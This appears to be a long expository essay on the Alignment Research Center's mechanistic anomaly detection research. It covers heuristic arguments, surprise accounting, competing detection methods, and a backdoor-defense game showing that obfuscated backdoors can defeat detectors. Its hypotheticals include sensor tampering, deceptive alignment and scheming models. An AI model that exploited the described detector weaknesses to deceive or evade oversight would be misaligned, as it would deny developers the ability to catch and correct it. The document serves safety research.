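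Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that the reason for which someone acts is one of the causes of the act. The reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that connects the act to it. He pointed out that a person can have a reason for an act and do it, but not for that reason. A man may visit a rich aunt because he likes her, while knowing that his visits improve his inheritance. For Davidson, affection is the reason he went if affection is what caused the visit.

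Developers have a similar question about a model, though this one doesn't involve desires and beliefs. Two mechanisms may each be able to produce a picture of a diamond, and the developers want to know which one produced this picture. ARC looks for a mechanistic explanation rather than a teleological one because, as Christiano puts it, the weights "screen off" the training process. If two companies trained models for opposite purposes and happened to get identical weights, the models would behave identically, and for the same mechanistic reasons.

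A network's weights and input are enough to account for its output, but they don't determine how to divide that account into reasons. The full arithmetic is different for every input, so a detector that compared it line by line would flag everything. Describing the computation only as "the network multiplied its inputs by its weights" would leave the detector with nothing to flag, since that is true of every output. A useful notion of a reason needs a level of detail between these two.

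The definition of a reason also has to work for very different models. ARC points out that a simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist, while a more complex one might simulate light and atoms, so that a diamond's persistence follows from the physics. Nobody expects to prove that the second model's weights make diamonds persist, so ARC wants an argument weaker than proof that still shows how the behaviour arises.

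### Presuming independence

ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base on a habit common among mathematicians. Someone who knows the averages of two quantities, but nothing about how they are related, can guess the average of their product by treating them as independent:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

The guess stands until somebody points out a connection.

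Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so there should be infinitely many twin primes, though no one has proved this.

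The same reasoning wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, and taking this into account reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3. For twin primes, considering parity raises the estimate, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

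A proof would have to rule out every other connection between the two events, while a heuristic argument only has to include the connections somebody has noticed. This makes a heuristic argument much easier to find, but always open to revision. Christiano and colleagues think it can still show why something is true. If there are infinitely many twin primes, they expect the reason to be the one just given, not some undiscovered fact about primes.

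To use such arguments in a detector, developers would need the heuristic estimator mentioned earlier for safe distillation. ARC uses the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120 to illustrate how the estimator should respond to arguments. Without any arguments, the best guess for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90.

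Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. The estimator should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also presume independence unless someone has given a reason not to.

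The estimate is not required to improve with every valid argument, because that is impossible. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who looks for valid but misleading arguments will usually find some, so a detector's verdict could depend on who chose its arguments.

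In 2024, Christiano and colleagues added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can calculate that its estimate is probably too low, it should have given a higher one. They have not found a satisfactory way to define this principle precisely. ARC rejected one family of definitions that had seemed promising after running into obstacles on two fairly simple problems, including estimating the average product of several normally distributed quantities.

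### A small example of two reasons

The idea is easier to see in a model with only three inputs. Let X, U and V be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model computes

A = X + U and B = X + V,

and outputs the product AB. Since A and B both average 0, the presumption of independence predicts that AB averages 0 as well. On the trusted set it averages 1. Multiplying out the product shows why:

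AB = X² + XV + UX + UV.

The last three terms average 0 because each is the product of two independent quantities. The first term averages 1, the variance of X. So the usual reason for the average is that A and B share the input X.

On a new input with X = 0 and U = V = 3, A and B are both 3, so the output is 9. The first three terms are all 0, so the whole 9 comes from UV, which contributed nothing to the average on the trusted set. An input with X = 3 and U = V = 0 gives the same values of A, B and the output, but the whole 9 comes from X². A, B and the output are therefore not enough to tell the two inputs apart, even though the usual reason accounts for only the second output.

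The calculation depends on exactly what the developers want to explain, though it doesn't refer to what A and B are for or whether the model is trying to achieve anything. UV contributes to the variance of AB but not to its average of 1. If X, U and V are normally distributed, the variance of AB is 5, with X² contributing 2 and each of the other terms 1. UV is therefore a new reason if the developers want to explain the average, and a minor but ordinary one if they want to explain the variation, so a detector could give different answers in the two cases. ARC has posed the problem both ways. Its 2022 outline refers to the reasons that explain the variance of f on the trusted set, while its 2024 work starts from the reasons why a model's average loss is low.

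### Carrying the estimate through a network

A real model computes its output in many steps, so an estimator has to carry its guesses from each step to the next. Christiano and colleagues work out how to do this for circuits that add and multiply numbers, with independent, normally distributed inputs.

The crudest method, mean propagation, keeps only an estimated average for each step. It adds the averages at an addition and multiplies them at a multiplication. This gives the wrong answer when the quantities being multiplied are correlated. For example, if z has mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

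Covariance propagation also keeps an estimate of how each pair of quantities varies together. At a multiplication it uses

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B).

In the small example, A and B have a covariance of 1 because both contain X, so the method gives 0 × 0 + 1 = 1, the correct answer. However, carrying covariances through a multiplication requires knowing how three quantities vary together, and covariances describe only pairs. Christiano and colleagues handle this by assuming that the three are jointly normal, which extends the presumption of independence to larger groups.

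Keeping every covariance takes a lot of computation, because a circuit with a million steps has about half a trillion pairs. A simpler version keeps only the pairs on a list and treats the rest as unrelated. The list is the argument, and a reason is a connection that somebody has put on the list and that changes the estimate. This is about as concrete as ARC's notion of a reason has become.

Three quantities can be connected even if every pair of them is independent. Suppose X and Y are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z = XY. Each pair is independent, but the product XYZ is always 1. Christiano and colleagues capture such connections with cumulants, which measure the dependence among a group of quantities that its smaller subgroups don't account for. For three quantities with mean 0, the joint cumulant is E[XYZ], which equals 1 here. Cumulant propagation assumes that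 a group's cumulant is zero unless someone has pointed out an interaction among its members.

When the method keeps only some of the cumulants, its estimates can contradict one another, and it may even give a negative average for the square of a real number. Covariance propagation often gave more reasonable answers than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow networks, but Christiano and colleagues could not justify it formally. They also say it is easy to build circuits on which it does worse than no estimate at all.

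Researchers have since made progress. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a version of cumulant propagation that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. This result holds on average over networks with random weights. Training puts structure into the weights, and ARC says it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate.

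### Measuring how much an explanation explains

Even with a perfect estimator, developers would have to choose between explanations. Someone can always explain why a circuit outputs TRUE by checking every input in turn, which is valid and completely unenlightening. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score for comparing explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

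Both parts are measured in bits, and a lower total is better. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The first part counts how often the explanation worked out by chance, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation.

The worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, which feed a top half and a bottom half. Each half has seven AND and OR gates with some NOT gates among them, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads.

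First, the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Second, in the first layer, an input passes through a NOT gate in one half of the circuit exactly when it does not in the other, and in later layers the NOT gates in the two halves match. Specifying this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. This pattern makes the halves a little more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78 per cent. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa, which takes another seven bits to specify. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

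| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the swapped AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second observation is almost worthless by itself, but the third depends on it. ARC also knows when to stop looking in this case, because the circuit's builder made the top half at random and then copied and negated it. Any further structure should be there only by chance.

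The score works sensibly for models that memorise. If a network has stored a set of unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of its answers, because no shorter explanation does better. If the network has learned a rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total than the lookup table.

Counting bits is easy in this circuit because each pattern either holds or does not. In a large network, somebody would have to decide which steps of an explanation are coincidences, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they do not know how to measure this in general. Even the explanation with the fewest bits might not divide the model's computation where a person would. For example, such an explanation of why diamonds appear on camera might not separate a real diamond from a convincing picture of one.

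### Other ways to say that two reasons are the same

Several other methods could replace heuristic arguments. They differ mainly in what they count as the same reason, and the small example shows these differences.

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what they represent. Researchers replace activations with ones recorded on other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If the behaviour persists, the test has not refuted the hypothesis. On this view, two inputs produce an output for the same reason if the relevant parts of their computations are interchangeable.

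Suppose the hypothesis is that AB averages 1 because of X, and that U and V do not matter. Replacing U and V with values from other trusted inputs leaves the average over the trusted set at 1. For the input with X = 3, the output averages 9 over many such replacements, which matches the original. For the input with X = 0, it averages 0, but the model's actual output was 9, so the hypothesis fails only on the second input, as it should. ARC considers causal scrubbing a plausible alternative to heuristic arguments and expects it to run into similar difficulties.

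Erik Jenner, who also works on mechanistic anomaly detection, has proposed looking for abstractions of a model's computation. An abstraction consists of a simplified version of the computation and a rule for translating the model's activations into states of the simplified version. It is a good abstraction if running the model for a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the simplified version for a step.

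A model might work out whether the diamond is safe and then draw the picture. On the trusted set, a two-step abstraction is enough, in which "safe" leads to a picture of a diamond and "not safe" leads to a picture of an empty stand. If a robber takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the simplified state is "not safe" but the model still draws a diamond. The abstraction fails here, and a detector can flag the failure even if nobody knows what the two states mean. Two outputs have the same reason if the same simplified steps lead to both. Developers still have to decide how much to simplify, because a cruder abstraction fails less often.

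Measuring the distance between activations is much simpler. Developers record the model's activations on the trusted set, fit a statistical distribution to them, and flag any input whose activations lie too far from the centre. This treats similar activations as a sign of the same reason. In the small example, a detector that used A and B could not distinguish the two new inputs. One that used X, U and V would put the first input, with U = V = 3, about 4.2 standard deviations from the centre, and the second, with X = 3, exactly 3 away. It might well flag both, although the usual reason fully accounts for the second. Distance measures how rare the activations are, but it doesn't identify the reason for the output. Keenan and colleagues add that an adversary can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal.

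Keenan and colleagues use influence functions instead. They make many small random changes to the trained weights and record how the model's loss on each input changes. If the losses on two inputs tend to move together, the model probably relies on the same weights for both, which they take as a sign of a shared mechanism. A new input has no correct label, so they measure the loss against the model's own answer. The detector flags inputs whose losses do not move with those on the trusted set.

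To see how this works in the small example, put an adjustable weight, initially 1, on each input:

A = aX + uU and B = bX + vV.

When X = 3 and U = V = 0, small changes to a and b alter the output, while changes to u and v have no effect. When X = 0 and U = V = 3, the output responds to u and v but not to a or b. On the trusted set, the average of AB responds to a and b but not to u or v. The output for the input with X = 3 therefore responds to the same parameters as the trusted average, while the output for the input with X = 0 does not.

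Some evidence suggests that this works in real networks too. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier research in which influence functions detected shared reasoning steps in large language models and distinguished the circuits that a small model used for two arithmetic tasks. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a hidden mechanism should depend mainly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted outputs, because somebody would notice if it disturbed the model's normal performance. This argument fits a backdoor that an attacker has added to a working model. It is less reassuring about Christiano's paperclip model, which would use the same knowledge and planning both to answer honestly and to rebel.

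### What "mechanistic" rules out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would not count most of these methods as fully mechanistic. ARC usually explains the word, as it does in its 2026 overview, as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole model, to each of its parts, and to anything derived from them. For example, if the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, one may not conclude that they do so in general.

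The overview's example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 600 score +1 and 400 score −1. The ordinary estimate of the average is (600 − 400)/1,000 = 0.2, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated. It therefore assigns an expected score of 0 to every unchecked number and estimates the average as 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

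A result of 600 out of 1,000 is strong evidence of a pattern, and Christiano and colleagues agree. If a circuit outputs TRUE on 1,000 random inputs, they find this more convincing than a heuristic argument that it nearly always does so. But they argue that the test does not show why the circuit behaves this way. Someone could run the same test on a circuit whose workings an encryption scheme had completely hidden, and would learn just as much. A heuristic argument has to identify the structure that produces the behaviour, and a detector needs that structure to check whether it is still responsible on a new input.

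Activation distances and influence functions fall short by this standard because both learn what is normal from a sample. Causal scrubbing comes closer because it starts from a hypothesis about the model's structure, but the researcher still tests that hypothesis on a limited number of inputs. These methods may work well on existing models, but they lack an argument that they would keep working on a model whose behaviour on the sample is misleading.

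The overview makes an exception to the strict standard. It allows developers to learn about the inputs by sampling them, because nobody can work out from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. It is stricter about the model itself because training has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us", whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way (leaving aside deliberately poisoned data). Although the definition of a mechanistic explanation does not mention deception, the possibility of deception is a large part of why ARC wants the definition to be so strict. Someone who thought deception unlikely could reasonably settle for one of the easier methods.

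Inspecting a model one piece at a time is also not enough. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, so checking each neuron in turn would miss deceptive alignment, which depends on how the parts interact. The overview therefore aims to divide the model into pieces that are simple and unable to "conspire" with one another. In practice, this means writing the final estimate as a sum of terms that nobody has reason to think are correlated.

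### When the explanation holds but the diamond is gone

Ramana Kumar argued, in a comment on ARC's 2022 outline, that a mechanistic explanation might be the wrong kind of explanation for catching a thief, even if ARC finds an exact notion of one. There are two explanations for why the model predicts diamonds on the trusted set. The ordinary one is that there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work, and the model is good at predicting what cameras show. The mechanistic one, π, describes how the model's circuits turn the trusted inputs into pictures of a diamond. The detector checks the mechanistic explanation, although people care about the ordinary one.

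Kumar worries that π could still hold after the ordinary explanation has failed. The circuits that seem to represent an object staying in place may represent something else that coincides with it on the trusted set. Or the model may have a concept roughly like "diamond" that people would reject if they understood it. On some new input, π would then fully explain the predicted picture, and the detector would raise no flag even though the diamond was gone. Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, imagined a model whose alien philosophy includes a notion of object permanence that a robber could exploit.

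Christiano replied that he was willing to assume the model's concepts were arbitrarily strange, but that he could not see how the case would work in detail. If nothing in the world is making the diamond look undisturbed, and the model is simply wrong about what the camera will show, then developers can correct an ordinary mistake by training on the new data. If something is making it look undisturbed, such as a fake diamond or a doctored camera, and the model correctly predicts the result, then it must have worked out the effect of the fake or the doctoring somewhere. π would have to cover that computation as well as the usual one.

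He added that the detector needs only one explanation that accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour but not for the new prediction. So a version of π broad enough to cover both does no harm if a narrower one also exists.

This is a good reply when tampering adds a step to the model's computation. It is weaker if a model handles a real diamond and a substitute in exactly the same way, because then there may be no narrower explanation. Christiano tentatively believed that this could not happen in a model that predicts the substitution correctly, and he asked for counterexamples.

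Kumar later argued that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still accounts for its prediction, but if the model knows this, the usual explanation has already failed. It seemed to him that ARC had defined knowledge in terms of mechanistic explanations and then declared the problem solved.

Christiano answered that people can often judge whether a model knows something before they have a definition, and can look for cases where that judgement disagrees with the explanations. They could also avoid the word "know" and look directly for a trained model that pursues a coherent, complex plan to tamper with the sensors, even though no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the usual reason. The detector would still contain no definition of a plan, but the people deciding whether ARC had chosen the right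 notion of a reason would have to recognise plans using their ordinary understanding of agents and goals.

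## Finding the explanation and telling mechanisms apart

Even with an exact definition of a reason, developers would have two computational problems. They would need to find the usual reason inside a network with perhaps a trillion parameters, and to tell whether that reason or some other mechanism produced each new output. Small mathematical examples show how the second problem could be impossible.

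### Whether a test always exists

Christiano conjectured that whenever a computation can produce the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient test can identify which one produced it in a given case. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes this conjecture as the organisation's "plan A".

In the simplest case, a circuit outputs 1 if A or B is true, and the test is to look at A and B separately. Another of Christiano's examples, from his comments on ARC's 2022 outline, uses the determinant of a large random matrix in which most entries are 0. The determinant is a sum with one term for each way of picking a non-zero entry from every row so that no two share a column. When the determinant is 0, it is usually because no such choice exists. Very rarely, there are several choices and their terms cancel. To find out which happened, one can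 keep the zeros in place, replace the other entries with new random numbers and recalculate. The determinant will be 0 again if there was no valid choice, but a cancellation would almost certainly not recur.

The hardest example Christiano had found comes from testing whether a number is prime.

### A number that looks prime

The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether

a^n = a (mod n),

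which means that a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. A prime passes for every a. Nearly all other numbers fail for some a, and trying a second random value catches most of those that passed the first time. But there are exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, that pass for every a without being prime. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

561 passes because of a coincidence. Its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. If a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that does not divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, it also divides a^561, and both remainders are 0. Since a^561 and a leave the same remainder when divided by each of the three primes,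 they also leave the same remainder when divided by their product, 561.

A prime and a Carmichael number therefore produce the same result in different ways. A slightly longer calculation, the Rabin–Miller test, can tell them apart. Since 560 = 16 × 35, one can start with a^35 and keep squaring. For a = 2, the remainders modulo 561 are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
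| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |

The last step shows that 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If p is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo p are 1 and −1, because a prime that divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide one of the two factors. Modulo 561, −1 is the same as 560, so 67 is neither 1 nor −1, and 561 cannot be prime. In this case the calculation also reveals two factors of 561, since 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with it and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17.

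Suppose people knew only the Fermat test and used an AI system to search for a large prime with some other property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. ARC compares this with sensor tampering. A predictor might forecast whether a camera will show a diamond using a calculation that gives the same answer for a real diamond and a doctored camera, just as the Fermat test gives the same answer for 561 and a prime. A planning program that searched for plans with good forecasts could then choose tampering, and nothing in the predictor would reveal it.

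In some sense such a predictor would not "know" that the diamond was gone, and it could not report the theft even if it were built to answer honestly. Christiano finds this situation extremely weird but still wants to rule it out, because the plan would be just as dangerous whether or not people called it an alignment failure.

### What would refute the conjecture

A counterexample would need a function that can output 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms, and good reason to believe that no efficient test can tell which mechanism produced a given 1. Primality testing might have been a counterexample if mathematicians had found that the Fermat test is almost always right and that no efficient test can distinguish the rare composite numbers that pass it from real primes.

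Christiano had no counterexample to the conjecture, but he did not find this very reassuring. The conjecture covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as for neural networks, and claims that broad are usually false. Without a definition of "distinct mechanisms", its supporters could also dismiss an apparent counterexample by deciding that the two mechanisms were not really distinct. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

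Even if a test always exists, developers have to find it. Mathematicians used the Fermat test long before the stronger tests of the 1970s, and Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into one of those automatically. Training might likewise produce a network that uses something like the Fermat test, while developers have no method for finding anything like Rabin–Miller. Christiano would like a recipe that describes the better test by pointing to parts of the weaker one, perhaps with an instruction to randomise them. He finds this plausible for one stronger test, which replaces a with a + X and checks whether (a + X)^n equals a + X^n.

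If the conjecture fails for sensor tampering, most other approaches face serious problems too. Rewarding a model for honest answers doesn't help if no efficient procedure could produce them, and studying the model's internals can't reveal a distinction that no efficient procedure can draw. ARC suggests that developers could instead make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task. They could also make the sensors robust enough that nobody tampers by accident, and then look for signs that the program proposing the plans is trying to tamper. Or they could define what it means for an AI system to know what is going on, and check that theirs does. The last two options depend on the concepts of "trying" and "knowing", which the method was supposed to avoid.

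### Hiding a mechanism on purpose

Cryptography gives a sharper example of a test that exists but that nobody can find. Suppose somebody obfuscates a circuit that outputs 1 if A or B is true, rewriting it so that it behaves identically but its workings are unreadable. An efficient test still exists, which is to undo the obfuscation and look at A and B, but someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way to find it.

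Christiano doesn't count this as a counterexample, because the conjecture is only that a test exists. He is also interested in a stronger version, in which describing the test never takes many more bits than describing the circuit. The obfuscated circuit satisfies this too, because it has to contain the secret key used to scramble it. Neither version implies that developers could find the test, which they would have to do to use it as a detector.

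Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this difficulty through a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f with yes-or-no outputs, taken from some agreed class of functions.
2. Somebody draws the trigger, x*, at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks another function in the class, f*, which must give a different answer from f on x* but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
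4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function it receives and see the function's outputs on other random inputs, but it cannot compare f with f*.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the defender could be helpless even against very simple functions. Suppose each function in the class answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could let f be the function that answers yes there, and let f* be one that answers yes somewhere else. This would in effect remove a backdoor, and the defender would see a function that answers no on the trigger, as an untouched function does on almost every input.

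If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". To achieve this, the defender takes a sample of the function's answers on other inputs, uses it to predict the answer on the input in question, repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender raises the alarm. The samples have to be small enough that most of them miss every input on which f and f* differ. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses about 0.15 per cent of the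 time at most.

This defence ignores mechanisms, and in general it takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. They show that the converse is false, using a rather artificial class of random functions.

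With decision trees, the defender can examine how the function reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the output. If every input is equally likely, a leaf reached after d tests receives 1/2^d of the inputs. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a long series of tests, either in the original tree or in the altered one. The defender counts the tests and raises an alarm if there are too many.

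For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and f and f* may differ on at most one input in 2^60. A random input reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep less than 0.1 per cent of the time, since 1,000/2^20 is about 0.00095. But the depth of the trigger's leaf in the original tree plus the depth of its leaf in the altered tree must be at least 60. If the first is less than 20, as it nearly always is, the second is more than 40. An alarm set at 20 questions would therefore almost never be wrong. It needs no examples and takes no longer than running the tree once.

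For ordinary circuits of manageable size, no defender that runs in polynomial time can do appreciably better than guessing if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The second is that there is efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the original.

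In the proof, f is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. To make f*, the attacker removes from the key the information needed to calculate the answer on the trigger, writes in the wrong answer for that input, and obfuscates the result. Writing in the correct answer instead would give a circuit that behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Without the removed part of the key, the correct answer looks like a random bit, so the defender cannot tell it from the wrong one.

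Even here, each altered circuit has an efficient test, which is to check whether the input is x*, but the defender has no way to discover this test. So the theorem does not refute Christiano's conjecture, though it shows that developers should not expect to find a test for every circuit they are given.

The game also differs from the vault in several ways. The defender looks for an output that differs from the original function's, whereas a predictor that foresees tampering may still predict the picture correctly. The game's trigger is random, but the conditions under which a scheming model would rebel probably are not. Ordinary training is also not designed to obfuscate a network. The theorem shows that a method for arbitrary finished circuits would fail in the worst case, but it does not establish how hard it is to understand the networks that training produces.

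### Searching inside a trained network

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls the search for explanations the programme's main technical risk, because there was no simple, intuitive argument that it should be feasible.

ARC hopes to search for an explanation while the model trains. As training adjusts the weights, a parallel process would adjust the explanation to improve some measure of its quality. The former ARC researcher who criticised the chess proposal also doubted in 2025 that this search could work, mainly because some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model.

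GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would involve the 2008 election and everything that led to it, none of which is in the network, so the search for an explanation has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training text. It must not treat "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to" as a brute fact, because deceptive alignment could be causing that regularity. He did not see how anyone would tell the two kinds of regularity apart.

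He also worried about how the search would use limited compute. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting the two facts. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better than one that just listed them, so the search might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for deception. ARC usually answered that an explanation needs to know only as much as the model does. He feared that this answer treated the model too much like a person, and he could not see what it would mean for the small network ARC was then studying, which finds the second-largest number in a list.

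Another option was for developers to attach a slow but reliable catastrophe detector to the model and ask why the detector so rarely raises an alarm. This should direct the search towards whatever matters for catastrophes. According to the researcher, ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's output back into the model.

One defender of the programme replied that ordinary training already makes this kind of choice. Nobody tells a language model which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general, yet it learns to do both, and a well-chosen score for explanations might work the same way. The researcher was not convinced, because training does not have to avoid producing a scheming model, but the search for an explanation has to expose scheming reliably, even when this does not help explain the model's good performance.

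ARC has since changed its position. In a 2026 reply, it said that everything in the model's own computation needs an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world may come from data. ARC had earlier been willing to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as an assumption in an explanation. It admitted in the reply that this was alarming, because "the model tells the truth" might have been accepted as an assumption too. Under the new position, an explanation of a chess program should let us estimate how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning, more accurately than we could by playing out a batch of games.

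The reply also suggests treating "Obama" and good behaviour differently by having the search prefer simple facts about the data. A handful of parameters can represent the fact that one name follows another, but the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not assume it as a fact about the world. As for the budget, a single explanation roughly as large as the model would cover everything training had built into it, and the estimator would run for longer to handle the remaining unstructured detail. The reply concedes that ARC must still decide which facts about the data to learn. It proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, because this should include anything the model could have learned.

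This answer is better than the old one, partly because it no longer depends on what a model "knows". But the search now has to do much more, because it must explain all of the model's computation. ARC accepts that this makes the agenda look more ambitious.

### A second AI to trust

Charlie Steiner raised a different objection in the comments on ARC's 2022 outline. If people need a second AI system to check that the first is acting for the usual reasons, they may need a third to check that the first has not fooled the second. And if they understand the second well enough not to need a third, perhaps they could have built the first to be just as well understood, which would make the second unnecessary.

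Christiano replied that there is not supposed to be a second AI. The detector would search for an explanation of the trusted behaviour, and then for a part of that explanation that still accounts for the trusted behaviour but not the new output. A computer could quickly check a candidate from either search, just as a completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. An untrustworthy searcher could therefore fail to find an answer, but could not get a bad one accepted. He agreed that training another AI system to detect whether something looks weird would not be progress, and that using the same AI techniques for the search as for the model would create further problems of deceptive alignment.

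The reply depends on having an exact standard for checking explanations, and ARC's later work has made it harder to defend. Christiano now hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, the same method that trains the models. ARC's *Competing with sampling* also drops the requirement that an estimator be able to verify the explanation it receives. It argues that training may pick out a network with some highly unusual property, which someone who watched training could report without having a short proof of it. The developers would instead rely on a guarantee that the method for finding explanations works on average over the random choices made in training. Such a method need not have aims of its own, so it is not the second AI Steiner had in mind, but people would have to trust it in a way that Christiano's original answer was meant to avoid.

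### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, ARC set a more concrete goal of estimating facts about a network's outputs at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs. If catastrophes are very rare, random testing is impractically slow. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18, and sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate it. Someone who knew the three conditions and knew they were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

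The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an explanation of a network's structure can always make up for the lack of random samples. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture says that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that the estimator:

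1. takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
2. has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance; and
3. is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy this requirement just by stating the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context, c, and a remainder, x, and requires the estimator to predict the average output over x in a randomly chosen context. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list every answer. The third condition still has no formal definition, although ARC says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide its research.

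Under the main version of the principle, a good explanation exists, but there may be no efficient way to find it. Obfuscation exposed the same gap in the conjecture about mechanisms. The gap is meant to be closed by a second version, "train and explain", which holds that every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm. The explaining algorithm takes about as long, has access to the same random choices, and builds up the explanation while training builds up the network. If this is right, training and explaining a model would take roughly twice as much computation as training it alone.

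The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center gives obfuscation as a reason for working this way. A finished network could in principle be as unreadable as an obfuscated circuit, but an observer who recorded each piece of structure as it formed would not have to unscramble the network. In the backdoor game, this would be like watching the attacker write f*. The overview calls this kind of monitoring necessary for detectors that can withstand an adversary.

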